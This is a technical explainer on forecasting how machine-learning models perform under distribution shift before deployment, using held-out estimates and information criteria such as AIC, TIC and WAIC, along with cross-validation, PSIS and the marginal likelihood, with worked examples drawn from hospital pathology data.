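# Predicting out-of-distribution generalization before deployment with information criteria and held-out estimates

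## What must be predicted, and from what information

Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a trained model performs on data from a different source than its training data. Developers usually evaluate a model on examples held out of training. Statisticians also use information criteria, which are scores that estimate loss on new data from the training data alone. Both approaches assume that new data will resemble the old. This assumption often fails after release, because the new data come from different users, different equipment or a later year. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and developers want to know before release how much it will reduce accuracy.

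In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect breast cancer in small image patches of lymph-node tissue. The patches came from ten microscope slides at each of five Dutch hospitals. The researchers trained the network on about 302,000 patches from three hospitals and held out another 33,560 from the same slides. It classified 93.2% of the held-out patches correctly, averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. Its accuracy was 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which they had chosen because its images looked least like the others. Guessing would score 50%. A developer would need to know whether any information available before release at the fifth hospital could have predicted accuracy near 70% rather than 93%.

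That network was small by current standards, but the problem persists in a milder form in pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, trained classifiers on top of two such models. With one model, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on lung cancer subtypes fell from 82.7% within a hospital to 78.8% at a different one. With the other, on kidney cancer subtypes, it fell from 93.2% to 86.0%. Drops are also common in radiology. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, 81% of which lost accuracy on external data. A developer should therefore expect some loss, but it is hard to predict how large it will be for a particular model and hospital.

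### Loss under two distributions

A classifier assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to each possible label $y$ for an input $x$. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable label is correct. Log loss also takes confidence into account. For a single example it equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

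Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, each a distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label. The expected loss under each is the average over an unlimited supply of such pairs:

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[-\log p(y \mid x)], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[-\log p(y \mid x)].$$

If each mistake costs 1 and each correct answer 0, the same formulas give the error rate, which is one minus accuracy.

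The developer wants to know $L_Q$, or accuracy under $Q$. A held-out estimate from the training hospitals converges on $L_P$, and more held-out data only makes it a more precise estimate of $L_P$. For one network with 93.2% accuracy, 33,560 independent patches would give a sampling error of about 0.14 percentage points, though the real error is larger because the patches come from only 30 slides. Accuracy fell by 23 points at the fifth hospital. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, point out that the standard bounds on error have the same limit. Those bounds rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its own expected value but does not bound its distance from the expected value under another distribution.

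Several of the statistical scores are Bayesian. To describe them, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) and $D$ for the $n$ training examples.

- The prior, $\pi(\theta)$, is a distribution over parameter settings that the modeller fixes before looking at the data.
- The likelihood, $\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$, is the probability that one setting gives to all the training labels together.
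- The posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)$, is the prior reweighted by the likelihood, so that settings which fit the data well count for more.
- The predictive distribution, $p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$, averages the predictions of all settings, each with its posterior weight.

Suppose there are only two settings of the weights, equally probable under the prior, and the training labels are three times as probable under one as under the other. The posterior weights are then 3/4 and 1/4. If the more probable setting gives a new patch a 0.9 probability of cancer and the other gives it 0.5, the predictive probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Ordinary neural network training produces only one setting, so a developer who wants a posterior has to approximate it.

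*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) defines the generalization loss as the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on a new data point. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) targets the same quantity with the sign reversed and summed over $n$ points. Leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC both estimate this loss, written $L_P$ above, from the training data. Watanabe's theory assumes that a single unknown distribution generates both the training sample and the new point. Its results hold even if the model is wrong about that distribution, but they don't cover a new point drawn from a different one.

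### Kinds of shift

The difference between $L_Q$ and $L_P$ depends on what has changed. A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. In three of the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in that product stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs $P(x)$ change but the rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a laboratory that uses a different stain produces tissue images of a different colour, but a pathologist would still mark the same cells as cancer. Covariate shift seems to explain most of the drop in accuracy between the Dutch hospitals. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) describes a method for dividing a drop in accuracy between causes. It trained a simple classifier at each of the five hospitals, tested it at the other four, and attributed most of the loss to the change in inputs. A network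 can lose accuracy even when the rule is unchanged, because it can fit the old images with features that stop working on the new ones.

A change in class frequencies, also called prior shift, alters $P(y)$ but not the appearance of each class, $P(x \mid y)$. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If an X-ray's features are ten times as common with pneumonia as without it, the probability of pneumonia by Bayes' rule is about 84% at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH. A network with well-calibrated probabilities at one institution would therefore give badly wrong probabilities at the other.

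Differences in class frequency between training sites can also inflate a held-out score. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system of an X-ray almost without error. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; chance is 0.5.) A network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. When the researchers built training sets in which one site had roughly ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the score on held-out X-rays from those sites rose, but the gain did not carry over to the third system. Class frequency cannot explain the failure in the Dutch case, because Koh and colleagues balanced healthy and cancerous patches within each hospital. The information needed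 for such a shortcut is still present in pathology, though. De Jong and colleagues, whose results *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes, could predict the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy from the features of nine out of ten foundation models.

Under concept shift, the rule $P(y \mid x)$ changes. Kouw and Loog give the example of a model that predicts whether a flu patient will have complications. When the clinic starts to count further events as complications, the correct answers for the same patients change.

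Lastly, deployment may bring new kinds of input, such as a tumour type that no training slide contained. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) treats these inputs as separate from the other three cases, because the correct label is missing from the model's list of possible answers. The model's accuracy on them is therefore zero, however well it performs on other inputs.

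Real shifts usually combine several types. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes models trained on diagnosis codes before the coronavirus pandemic. These models got worse from 2020, as new codes arrived and the frequencies of codes and the relations between them changed. Distinguishing the types still matters, because the type of shift determines which data could reveal it. If only the rule relating inputs to labels changes, the inputs keep the same distribution, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the change. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target.

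### Information budgets

Methods for predicting performance differ in the data they require. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) calls the data a method requires its "information budget". Comparing two methods with different budgets as direct alternatives can mislead. Most methods in the field have one of four budgets.

| Information budget | In the hospital case | Methods that use it |
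|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled patches from the three training hospitals | WAIC, leave-one-out cross-validation, marginal likelihood, measures of how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights |
| Labelled held-out data | Further labelled patches from the same three hospitals | Held-out accuracy and log loss |
| Labelled data from a stand-in shift | Labelled patches from the fourth hospital | Accuracy on the stand-in; choosing a predictor by its record there |
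| Unlabelled deployment inputs | Patches from the fifth hospital, without a pathologist's marks | Estimates from the model's confidence, or from agreement between models |

The last budget normally includes the second as well. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, gives each method a trained model, a labelled validation set and the unlabelled test inputs. Unlabelled data can be plentiful where labels are scarce. The full Dutch collection has 1,000 slides, and pathologists marked the tumours on only 50.

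A substitute shift is useful to the extent that it resembles the real one. In the Dutch case, accuracy at the fourth hospital was a better forecast than accuracy on the held-out patches, but it was still almost 15 percentage points too high. Part of that error arose because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which inflates the score there. They concluded that testing at a single outside hospital may not be enough.

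### A number, a ranking or a choice

"Predicting generalization" can mean estimating a given model's accuracy or loss in deployment, ranking several candidate models, or choosing one to release. Yu and colleagues note that only a few methods estimate accuracy itself, while most produce a score that should rise and fall with it. Such a score has no units, so it is little help to a developer deciding whether a single model is good enough.

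Suppose three models will turn out to have accuracies of 80%, 74% and 65% at a new hospital, and two predictors are available beforehand.

| | True accuracy | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 92% | 60% |
| Model B | 74% | 94% | 50% |
| Model C | 65% | 90% | 40% |
| Mean absolute error | | 19 points | 23 points |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation | | 0.33 | 1 |
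| Regret | | 6 points | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between predicted and true values, which for Predictor 1 is (12 + 20 + 25) / 3 = 19. The two correlations depend only on the order of the models. Spearman's is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. Predictor 1 swaps A and B, so the squared differences sum to 2 and $\rho$ = 0.5. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1) / 3. Regret is the accuracy lost by choosing the model the predictor ranks first. Predictor 1 ranks B first, and B is 6 points worse than A. Dividing this loss by the 15-point gap between the best and worst candidates gives a normalized regret of 0.4.

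Predictor 2 has the larger error but makes the better choice. Its perfect ranking is weak evidence of skill, because three models have only six possible orders and rank correlations are informative only over many more candidates. Conversely, a predictor sometimes ranks a large, varied pool well but fails to identify the top few models.

The quantity being predicted also matters. Nakai and colleagues compute regret on the gap between training accuracy and accuracy after the shift, and warn that a small gap does not necessarily mean high accuracy. A model that scores 70% in training and 68% in deployment has a gap of only 2 points, but a developer would rather release one that scores 99% and 85%, despite its 14-point gap.

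### What "before deployment" rules out

A forecast made before deployment cannot use correct labels for deployment inputs. Even a few such labels can improve a model substantially. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. A developer who can get such a labeled slide should use it, but is then measuring or repairing the model's performance at that hospital rather than forecasting it.

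Unlabelled deployment inputs are only sometimes available before deployment. A hospital can hand over archived slides months before it switches a system on, but the maker of a product for the general public often cannot know who will use it or for what, so it has no such sample. Vardi and colleagues treat these as separate settings, one with unlabelled images from the target hospital and one in which the target is unknown during training.

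Outcomes can also leak into a forecast through the choice of method. A researcher who tries forty scores on a shifted test set and reports the best has used the deployment labels, even if that score can be computed from training data alone. Nakai and colleagues guard against this by deciding whether a high or a low value of each score counts as good before they look at any shifted result.

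## WAIC and cross-validation

The methods in this section need the least information, only the training data. A model's loss on its own training examples is easy to compute, but it underestimates $L_P$, the expected loss on new data from the same source. The information criteria AIC, TIC and WAIC add a correction to the training loss. Cross-validation estimates $L_P$ by training the model on part of the training data and testing it on the rest.

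### Why training loss is too low

One example is a model that treats each observation $y$ as normal with a known variance of 1, so its only parameter is the unknown mean $\theta$. Its log loss on one observation is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, and the $\theta$ that best fits $n$ observations is their average, $\bar y$.

If the true mean is $\mu$, the squared distance from $\mu$ averages 1, for training points and new points alike. The squared distance from $\bar y$ averages $1 - 1/n$ for training points, since $\bar y$ is the value that makes their squared distances smallest. For new points it averages $1 + 1/n$, since $\bar y$ misses $\mu$ by a little. Log loss contains half the squared distance, so the training loss is too low by $1/n$ on average. For $n = 100$ that is 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.)

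The general reason, according to *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025), is that the training loss uses the data twice, first to estimate the parameters and then to measure the loss.

### From AIC to TIC

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) extends this correction to a model with $d$ parameters. Let $L_n(\theta)$ be the average training loss at a setting $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the setting that minimises it. Then

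$$\text{AIC} = L_n(\hat\theta) + \frac{d}{n}.$$

Each parameter adds $1/n$ to the penalty, as in the one-parameter case. The formula is valid only if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) drops that condition, and the same derivation gives both formulas.

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimize the expected loss $L_P$, and let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ be the estimation error. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $L_P$ at $\theta^*$, which measures the curvature of the loss there.

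1. The expected loss of the fitted model is $L_P(\hat\theta) \approx L_P(\theta^*) + \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. There is no linear term because $\theta^*$ is the minimum of $L_P$.
2. Its training loss is $L_n(\hat\theta) \approx L_n(\theta^*) - \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, because $\hat\theta$ is the minimum of $L_n$.
3. Averaged over possible training sets, $L_n(\theta^*)$ equals $L_P(\theta^*)$.
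4. Subtracting, the generalization gap averages $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^\top H\Delta]$.
5. In large samples $\Delta$ has covariance $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$, where $C$ is the covariance of the loss gradients of single examples. The gap is therefore $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)/n$.

Step 3 of the derivation assumes that the new data come from the training distribution $P$. If they come from another distribution $Q$, the developer needs $L_Q(\theta^*)$ but can estimate only $L_P(\theta^*)$ from the training set. The difference between the two does not shrink as $n$ grows. Step 1 also fails, because $\theta^*$ need not minimize $L_Q$.

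Estimating $H$ and $C$ from the training data gives

$$\text{TIC} = L_n(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat H^{-1}\hat C).$$

When the model contains the true distribution, $H = C$ and the trace is $d$, so TIC reduces to AIC. If the observations in the one-parameter example instead have variance 4 while the model still assumes 1, the curvature $H$ is still 1 but the gradients have variance 4. The TIC penalty becomes $4/n$, which matches a direct calculation of the gap, while the AIC penalty remains $1/n$.

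Both criteria require a single best setting and an invertible $H$, and neural networks have neither. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. According to *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019), most eigenvalues of $H$ in deep networks are close to zero, which makes its inverse very large. That paper computed TIC from only the larger eigenvalues, which is workable, but the derivation above doesn't justify it.

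### WAIC and the functional variance

WAIC does without the matrix inverse. It starts from the training loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution,

$$T = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D),$$

and adds the functional variance $V$ divided by $n$:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid D}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\big], \qquad \text{WAIC} = T + \frac{V}{n}.$$

To compute $V$, an analyst draws $S$ parameter settings from the posterior and records the log likelihood of each of the $n$ training examples under every draw. $V$ is the variance of each example's log likelihood across draws, summed over examples. An example has a large variance if the posterior still contains settings that fit it very differently.

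In the one-parameter example a short calculation is enough. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is normal, centred on $\bar y$, with variance $1/n$. The variance of the log likelihood at observation $y_i$ is

$$\frac{(y_i-\bar y)^2}{n} + \frac{1}{2n^2}.$$

Summing over observations gives the functional variance, $V = s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2n}$, where $s^2$ is the average squared distance of the training points from $\bar y$. For $n = 100$, $V$ averages 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995, which is about 1, the number of parameters. The predictive distribution is normal with variance 1.01. Its training loss averages 1.4140 nats, WAIC averages 1.4240, and the true expected loss on new data is 1.4239. If the observations have variance 4, $V$ is about 4 and agrees with TIC.

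By the same formula, observations farther from $\bar y$ add more to the penalty. A point one unit away contributes about 0.01 to $V$, and a point three units away contributes about 0.09. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* states more generally that more influential observations contribute more. It also distinguishes two versions of WAIC, both with the penalty $V/n$. The version above estimates the loss of the averaged prediction, and the other estimates the average loss of single posterior draws.

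Papers put these criteria on different scales, and the values can differ by a factor of $2n$.

| Scale | AIC | WAIC | WAIC in the example | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per example | $L_n(\hat\theta) + d/n$ | $T + V/n$ | 1.424 | lower |
| Total log predictive density (elpd) | $-nL_n(\hat\theta) - d$ | $-nT - V$ | −142.4 | higher |
| Deviance | $2nL_n(\hat\theta) + 2d$ | $2nT + 2V$ | 284.8 | lower |

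Watanabe's *WAIC and WBIC* uses the loss per example, as do the formulas above. Vehtari and colleagues use the total log predictive density. The deviance scale is the traditional one, as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) explain in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*.

Some printed formulas also contain errors, which the one-parameter example can quickly reveal. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) prints the TIC penalty without the division by $n$, which would give 1 instead of 0.01. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) prints the functional variance with the variance of $p$ in place of the variance of $\log p$, which would give about 0.03 instead of 1.

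### Cross-validation and its shortcut

In $k$-fold cross-validation, an analyst splits the training data into $k$ parts, fits the model $k$ times, leaving out a different part each time, and scores each fit on the part left out. With the common choice of $k = 10$, each fit uses 10% less data than the final model, so the estimate slightly understates the final model's predictive performance, though Vehtari and colleagues judge this bias small compared with the estimate's random error.

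Leave-one-out cross-validation takes $k = n$. Its loss is

$$\text{LOO} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}),$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the training set without example $i$. Averaged over possible training sets of size $n$, this equals the expected loss on a new example after training on $n-1$. The equality holds because the example left out and the new example have the same distribution. That is the step that needs new data from the training distribution, and $k$-fold cross-validation depends on it in the same way. In the case of the Dutch hospitals, leaving out one tissue patch at a time would estimate the loss on another patch from the three training hospitals.

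Fitting a model $n$ times is often too expensive. Importance sampling avoids it by reusing draws from the ordinary posterior. That posterior is proportional to the leave-one-out posterior multiplied by the likelihood of example $i$, so weighting each draw $\theta_s$ by $1/p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_s)$ removes the example's influence. The estimate becomes a harmonic mean:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) \approx \left(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S \frac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_s)}\right)^{-1}.$$

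Harmonic means are sensitive to small values. If three draws give the example a probability of 0.5 and a fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.38 but the harmonic mean is 0.04, because the fourth draw gets 94% of the weight. With influential examples, the weights can have infinite variance, and the result then depends on whether the sampler happened to draw a few extreme settings.

Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) reduces this problem. For each example, Vehtari and colleagues proceed as follows:

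1. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest 20% of the weights.
2. They replace those weights by the values expected under the fitted distribution.
3. They cap every weight at $S^{3/4}$ times the average smoothed weight.

The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, indicates when the estimate may be unreliable. Below 0.5, the raw weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 1, they have a finite mean but infinite variance, so convergence is slower, and above 1 even the mean is infinite. In practice, Vehtari and colleagues found good results up to 0.7. Above that, they advise refitting the model without the affected example, switching to $k$-fold cross-validation, or choosing a model that is less sensitive to outliers. WAIC has no diagnostic with comparable theoretical support, but based on simulations, Vehtari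 and colleagues suggest distrusting it if any single example contributes more than 0.4 to the functional variance.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes an analysis of 105 protein expression datasets in which exact leave-one-out would have taken 125 days and 10-fold cross-validation about 5 days. PSIS took less than a minute for all the models, although several of the left-out cases had $\hat k$ above 0.7.

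Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran each computation method 100 times on up to 37 combinations of model and dataset, many of which they chose for their difficulty. PSIS was accurate when every $\hat k$ was at most 0.7. When any $\hat k$ was higher, it was usually too optimistic. On one combination it overstated the total log predictive density by about 249 nats, while the bias estimated from a single run was about 10. On six others the estimated error was below 1 nat and the real error was between 1.1 and 3.4, so only the $\hat k$ check revealed the problem.

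Refitting the model for every fold, which statisticians usually treat as the gold standard, also failed in some cases. When the model was too narrow for its data, a few observations lay far out in the tails, and finite sampling made the total too pessimistic by 17 nats in one case and 78 in another. An error check that Vehtari and Bockting devised for refitting rejected all of these runs. They recommend starting with PSIS and moving on to methods that need more computation unless every $\hat k$ is at most 0.7 and the estimated total error is below 1 nat.

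All of these checks concern numerical error. If every $\hat k$ is below 0.7, the run has probably computed the leave-one-out loss correctly, but that is no evidence of how well the model will perform at a new hospital.

### Watanabe's equivalence

WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation look unrelated, but Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that they agree in large samples, even for singular models. The proof rests on one function,

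$$F(\alpha) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^\alpha\big].$$

The training loss $T$ is $-F(1)$. By the harmonic-mean identity, the leave-one-out loss is $F(-1)$. Let $F_k$ be the $k$-th derivative of $F$ at zero. The second derivative, $F_2$, is $V/n$. Expanding both losses around zero gives

$$\text{LOO} = -F_1 + \tfrac12F_2 - \tfrac16F_3 + \tfrac1{24}F_4 - \dots$$
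$$T = -F_1 - \tfrac12F_2 - \tfrac16F_3 - \tfrac1{24}F_4 - \dots$$

and therefore

$$\text{LOO} = T + \frac{V}{n} + \frac{1}{12}F_4 + \dots = \text{WAIC} + \frac{1}{12}F_4 + \dots$$

The remainder is of order $1/n^2$. In the one-parameter example with $n = 100$, the two scores differ by about one millionth of a nat on average.

The steps so far use only the training data, so they hold whatever the deployment data look like. New data matter only when we interpret WAIC as an estimate of the loss on a new example, an interpretation that comes from leave-one-out. WAIC therefore needs the same assumption as leave-one-out, that a new example has the same distribution as one left out.

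Watanabe's theorem has several conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameter space is bounded and closed, and the prior is smooth.
- The log likelihood is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Networks built from tanh units can satisfy this. Networks built from ReLU units, whose output has kinks, do not satisfy it as stated.
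- Near the best settings, the average excess loss is at least a fixed multiple of the average squared log likelihood ratio. This holds if the model can represent the true distribution, or if it is not singular. If the model is singular and also wrong, it may or may not hold.

A neural network fitted to real data is usually both singular and misspecified. The theorem also applies to the exact posterior, and Watanabe warns that WAIC and cross-validation may differ when the posterior is poorly approximated. They can differ in small samples even with the exact posterior. Vehtari and colleagues show that leaving out terms biases WAIC towards the training fit, which makes it too optimistic when the prior is weak or some observations are very influential. They therefore prefer PSIS.

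A second theorem in the same paper limits what either score can do for a single training set. The true excess is the true loss minus the loss of the best possible setting on new data. The leave-one-out excess is the leave-one-out loss minus that same setting's loss on the training sample. The two excesses add up to nearly a constant, $2\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which replaces half the parameter count as the measure of complexity in singular models. So although both scores are right on average over training sets, when one excess is larger than usual on a particular set, the other is smaller. In the one-parameter example, a sample whose average lands a distance $\delta$ from $\mu$ has a true excess of about $\delta^2/2$ and a leave-one-out excess of about $1/n - \delta^2/2$, so a larger $\delta$ makes the model worse but slightly improves its score.

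Watanabe checked both theorems on a network with three tanh hidden units and 18 weights. The data came from a network with one hidden unit, so the larger network was singular. He drew 100 training sets of 200 examples and sampled 2,000 weight settings from the posterior for each set.

| Average excess loss over 100 training sets | Nats |
|---|---|
| True loss on new data | 0.0264 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 |
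| Leave-one-out (importance sampling) | 0.0298 |
| Training loss | −0.0511 |

The correlation between WAIC and leave-one-out across training sets was 0.996. Their correlations with the true excess were −0.87 and −0.85, as the second theorem predicts. The older deviance information criterion (DIC) failed. Its standard form averaged −35 because it evaluates the network at the average of the posterior draws, and the average of equivalent sets of weights is generally not a good set of weights.

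### Moving the deployment mean

In the earlier one-parameter model with variance 1 and $n = 100$, suppose that the observations after release come from a distribution whose mean is higher by 2. This is a shift in the outcomes, not covariate shift, because the example has no inputs.

The expected squared distance between a new observation and $\bar y$ was 1.01 and is now 5.01. The predictive distribution has variance 1.01, so the expected log loss rises by

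$$\frac{5.01 - 1.01}{2 \times 1.01} \approx 1.98 \text{ nats},$$

from 1.42 to 3.40. WAIC stays at 1.42. Its ingredients are the 100 training observations and the posterior that follows from them, and neither has changed. The same goes for AIC, TIC and leave-one-out.

The usual error bars would not account for the rise in loss after the shift. In this example, WAIC varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats, so the loss after the shift is about 28 standard deviations away. A larger training set narrows the error bars but leaves the rise of 1.98 nats almost unchanged, since it approaches 2 nats as $n$ grows.

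Gelman and colleagues list shifted inputs among the settings a forecaster may face, but limit their analysis to cases where the inputs do not shift. They add that analysts can adapt cross-validation to more complex settings by changing what they hold out. Weighted versions of the criteria exist for shifts whose form the analyst knows in advance.

### Running WAIC on neural networks

Ordinary training returns a single setting of the weights, so the functional variance is zero and WAIC equals the training loss. With an approximate posterior, WAIC depends on how good the approximation is. In the one-parameter example, an approximation with half the correct standard deviation would give a functional variance of about 0.25 instead of 1.

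Sampling methods can get close to the true posterior, but the computation they require grows quickly with the size of the network. Naganuma and colleagues consider WAIC better suited in theory than TIC to networks that learn their own features, but say it requires too much computation at large scale. They instead used approximations to TIC on more than 5,000 networks of 12 architectures, the largest with about 134 million weights. Exact TIC was also infeasible, because computing it for ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory.

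The TIC estimates tracked the gap between training and validation loss well near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights throughout training. The correlation disappeared outside that regime. This is consistent with TIC's derivation, which requires a single minimum, because a nearly linear model comes closest to having one. TIC is therefore a poor substitute for WAIC in networks that learn their own features.

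Another way to cut the cost is to get two criteria from one set of samples. WBIC, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, estimates the negative log of the marginal likelihood. It is the average of the total training loss $nL_n(\theta)$ over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood has the exponent $1/\log n$. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, proved that

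$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\text{WAIC}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{WBIC}] - \lambda(\log n - 1) + \nu + o(1),$$

where $\nu$ is half the expected functional variance under the flattened posterior, divided by $\log n$. The term $o(1)$ vanishes as $n$ grows. In the one-parameter example both $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are about 0.5 and WBIC averages 143.7, so the right-hand side is 143.7 − 1.8 + 0.5 = 142.4, which matches $n$ times WAIC.

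Samples from the flattened posterior also supply an estimate of $\lambda$, so a developer who has computed WBIC could get WAIC without sampling the ordinary posterior. But Hayashi and colleagues bound the error of this shortcut by a term of order $\sqrt{\log n}/n$ per example. WAIC's whole penalty is of order $1/n$, so the bound allows an error as large as the penalty. They left numerical experiments for later work and describe the convergence of the usual sampler for networks, which adds noise to the training steps, as an open question.

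There is some evidence that a criterion of this family can detect overfitting. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (2024) reports an experiment without distribution shift in which estimates of WBIC made from training data alone rose steadily as networks overfitted and their validation loss increased.

Sheinkman and Wade compared WAIC with error outside the training range. They fitted small Bayesian neural networks to noisy samples of a one-dimensional curve, training on 370 points from the middle of the range and testing on 130 points beyond it. The networks had 20 to 2,000 hidden units, with either ReLU or sigmoid activations. They approximated the posterior with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, or mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. Networks with better WAIC tended to have lower error on the points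 outside the training range. PSIS gave almost the same results, although there were $\hat k$ warnings for some models.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Some of the networks, the wide sigmoid ones fitted with variational inference, learned nothing from the data and predicted badly everywhere, so almost any score would have ranked them last. The two inference methods also put WAIC on different scales, so Sheinkman and Wade could compare only networks fitted with the same method. And they measured squared error, whereas WAIC estimates log loss, which also depends on confidence. Outside the training range, the wide networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were so overconfident that their 95% intervals contained almost none of the true curve.

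## The marginal likelihood and its conditional version

WAIC and cross-validation estimate how well a model predicts once it has learned from the training data. The marginal likelihood, or evidence, measures how well the model predicts the training data as it learns from them, starting with predictions from the prior alone. It too needs only the training data, and some researchers have proposed using it to choose between neural networks without a held-out set.

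### A sum of predictions

The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

$$p(D) = \int \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If a model has two equally probable settings, and the training labels have probability 0.03 under one and 0.01 under the other, its marginal likelihood is the average, 0.02. If two models seemed equally plausible before the data were seen, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods is the odds between them afterward.

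The product rule of probability turns this average into a series of one-step-ahead predictions. With $D_{<i}$ for the first $i-1$ examples,

$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}).$$

The first term is a prediction from the prior alone, and the last is a prediction from all the other examples, as in leave-one-out cross-validation. The total doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

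Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, used this to prove an exact link between the two. Let $S_p$ be the average log probability that the model gives to a held-out example after training on $n-p$ others, averaged over every possible choice of the $p$ examples to hold out. Then

$$\log p(D) = \sum_{p=1}^n S_p.$$

In a random ordering, the term with $n-p$ examples before it measures how well the model predicts a random example after training on a random set of $n-p$ others. The marginal likelihood therefore adds up the leave-$p$-out cross-validation scores for every $p$, from leaving out one example to leaving out all of them.

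A developer who releases a model trained on all $n$ examples cares mainly about the terms with small $p$, but the marginal likelihood gives every term equal weight. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. As in cross-validation, every term scores an example from the training distribution.

### The price of a wide prior

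The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how much the early terms can matter. Observations are normal with variance 1 and unknown mean $\theta$, and this time the prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. Suppose that the average of 100 observations is exactly 0. Then

$$\log p(D) = \log p(D\mid\hat\theta) - \tfrac12\log(1+nv),$$

where $p(D\mid\hat\theta)$ is the likelihood of the data at the best-fitting mean.

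| | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation | 1 | 100 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.0995 | 0.1000 |
| Posterior width divided by prior width | 0.0995 | 0.0010 |
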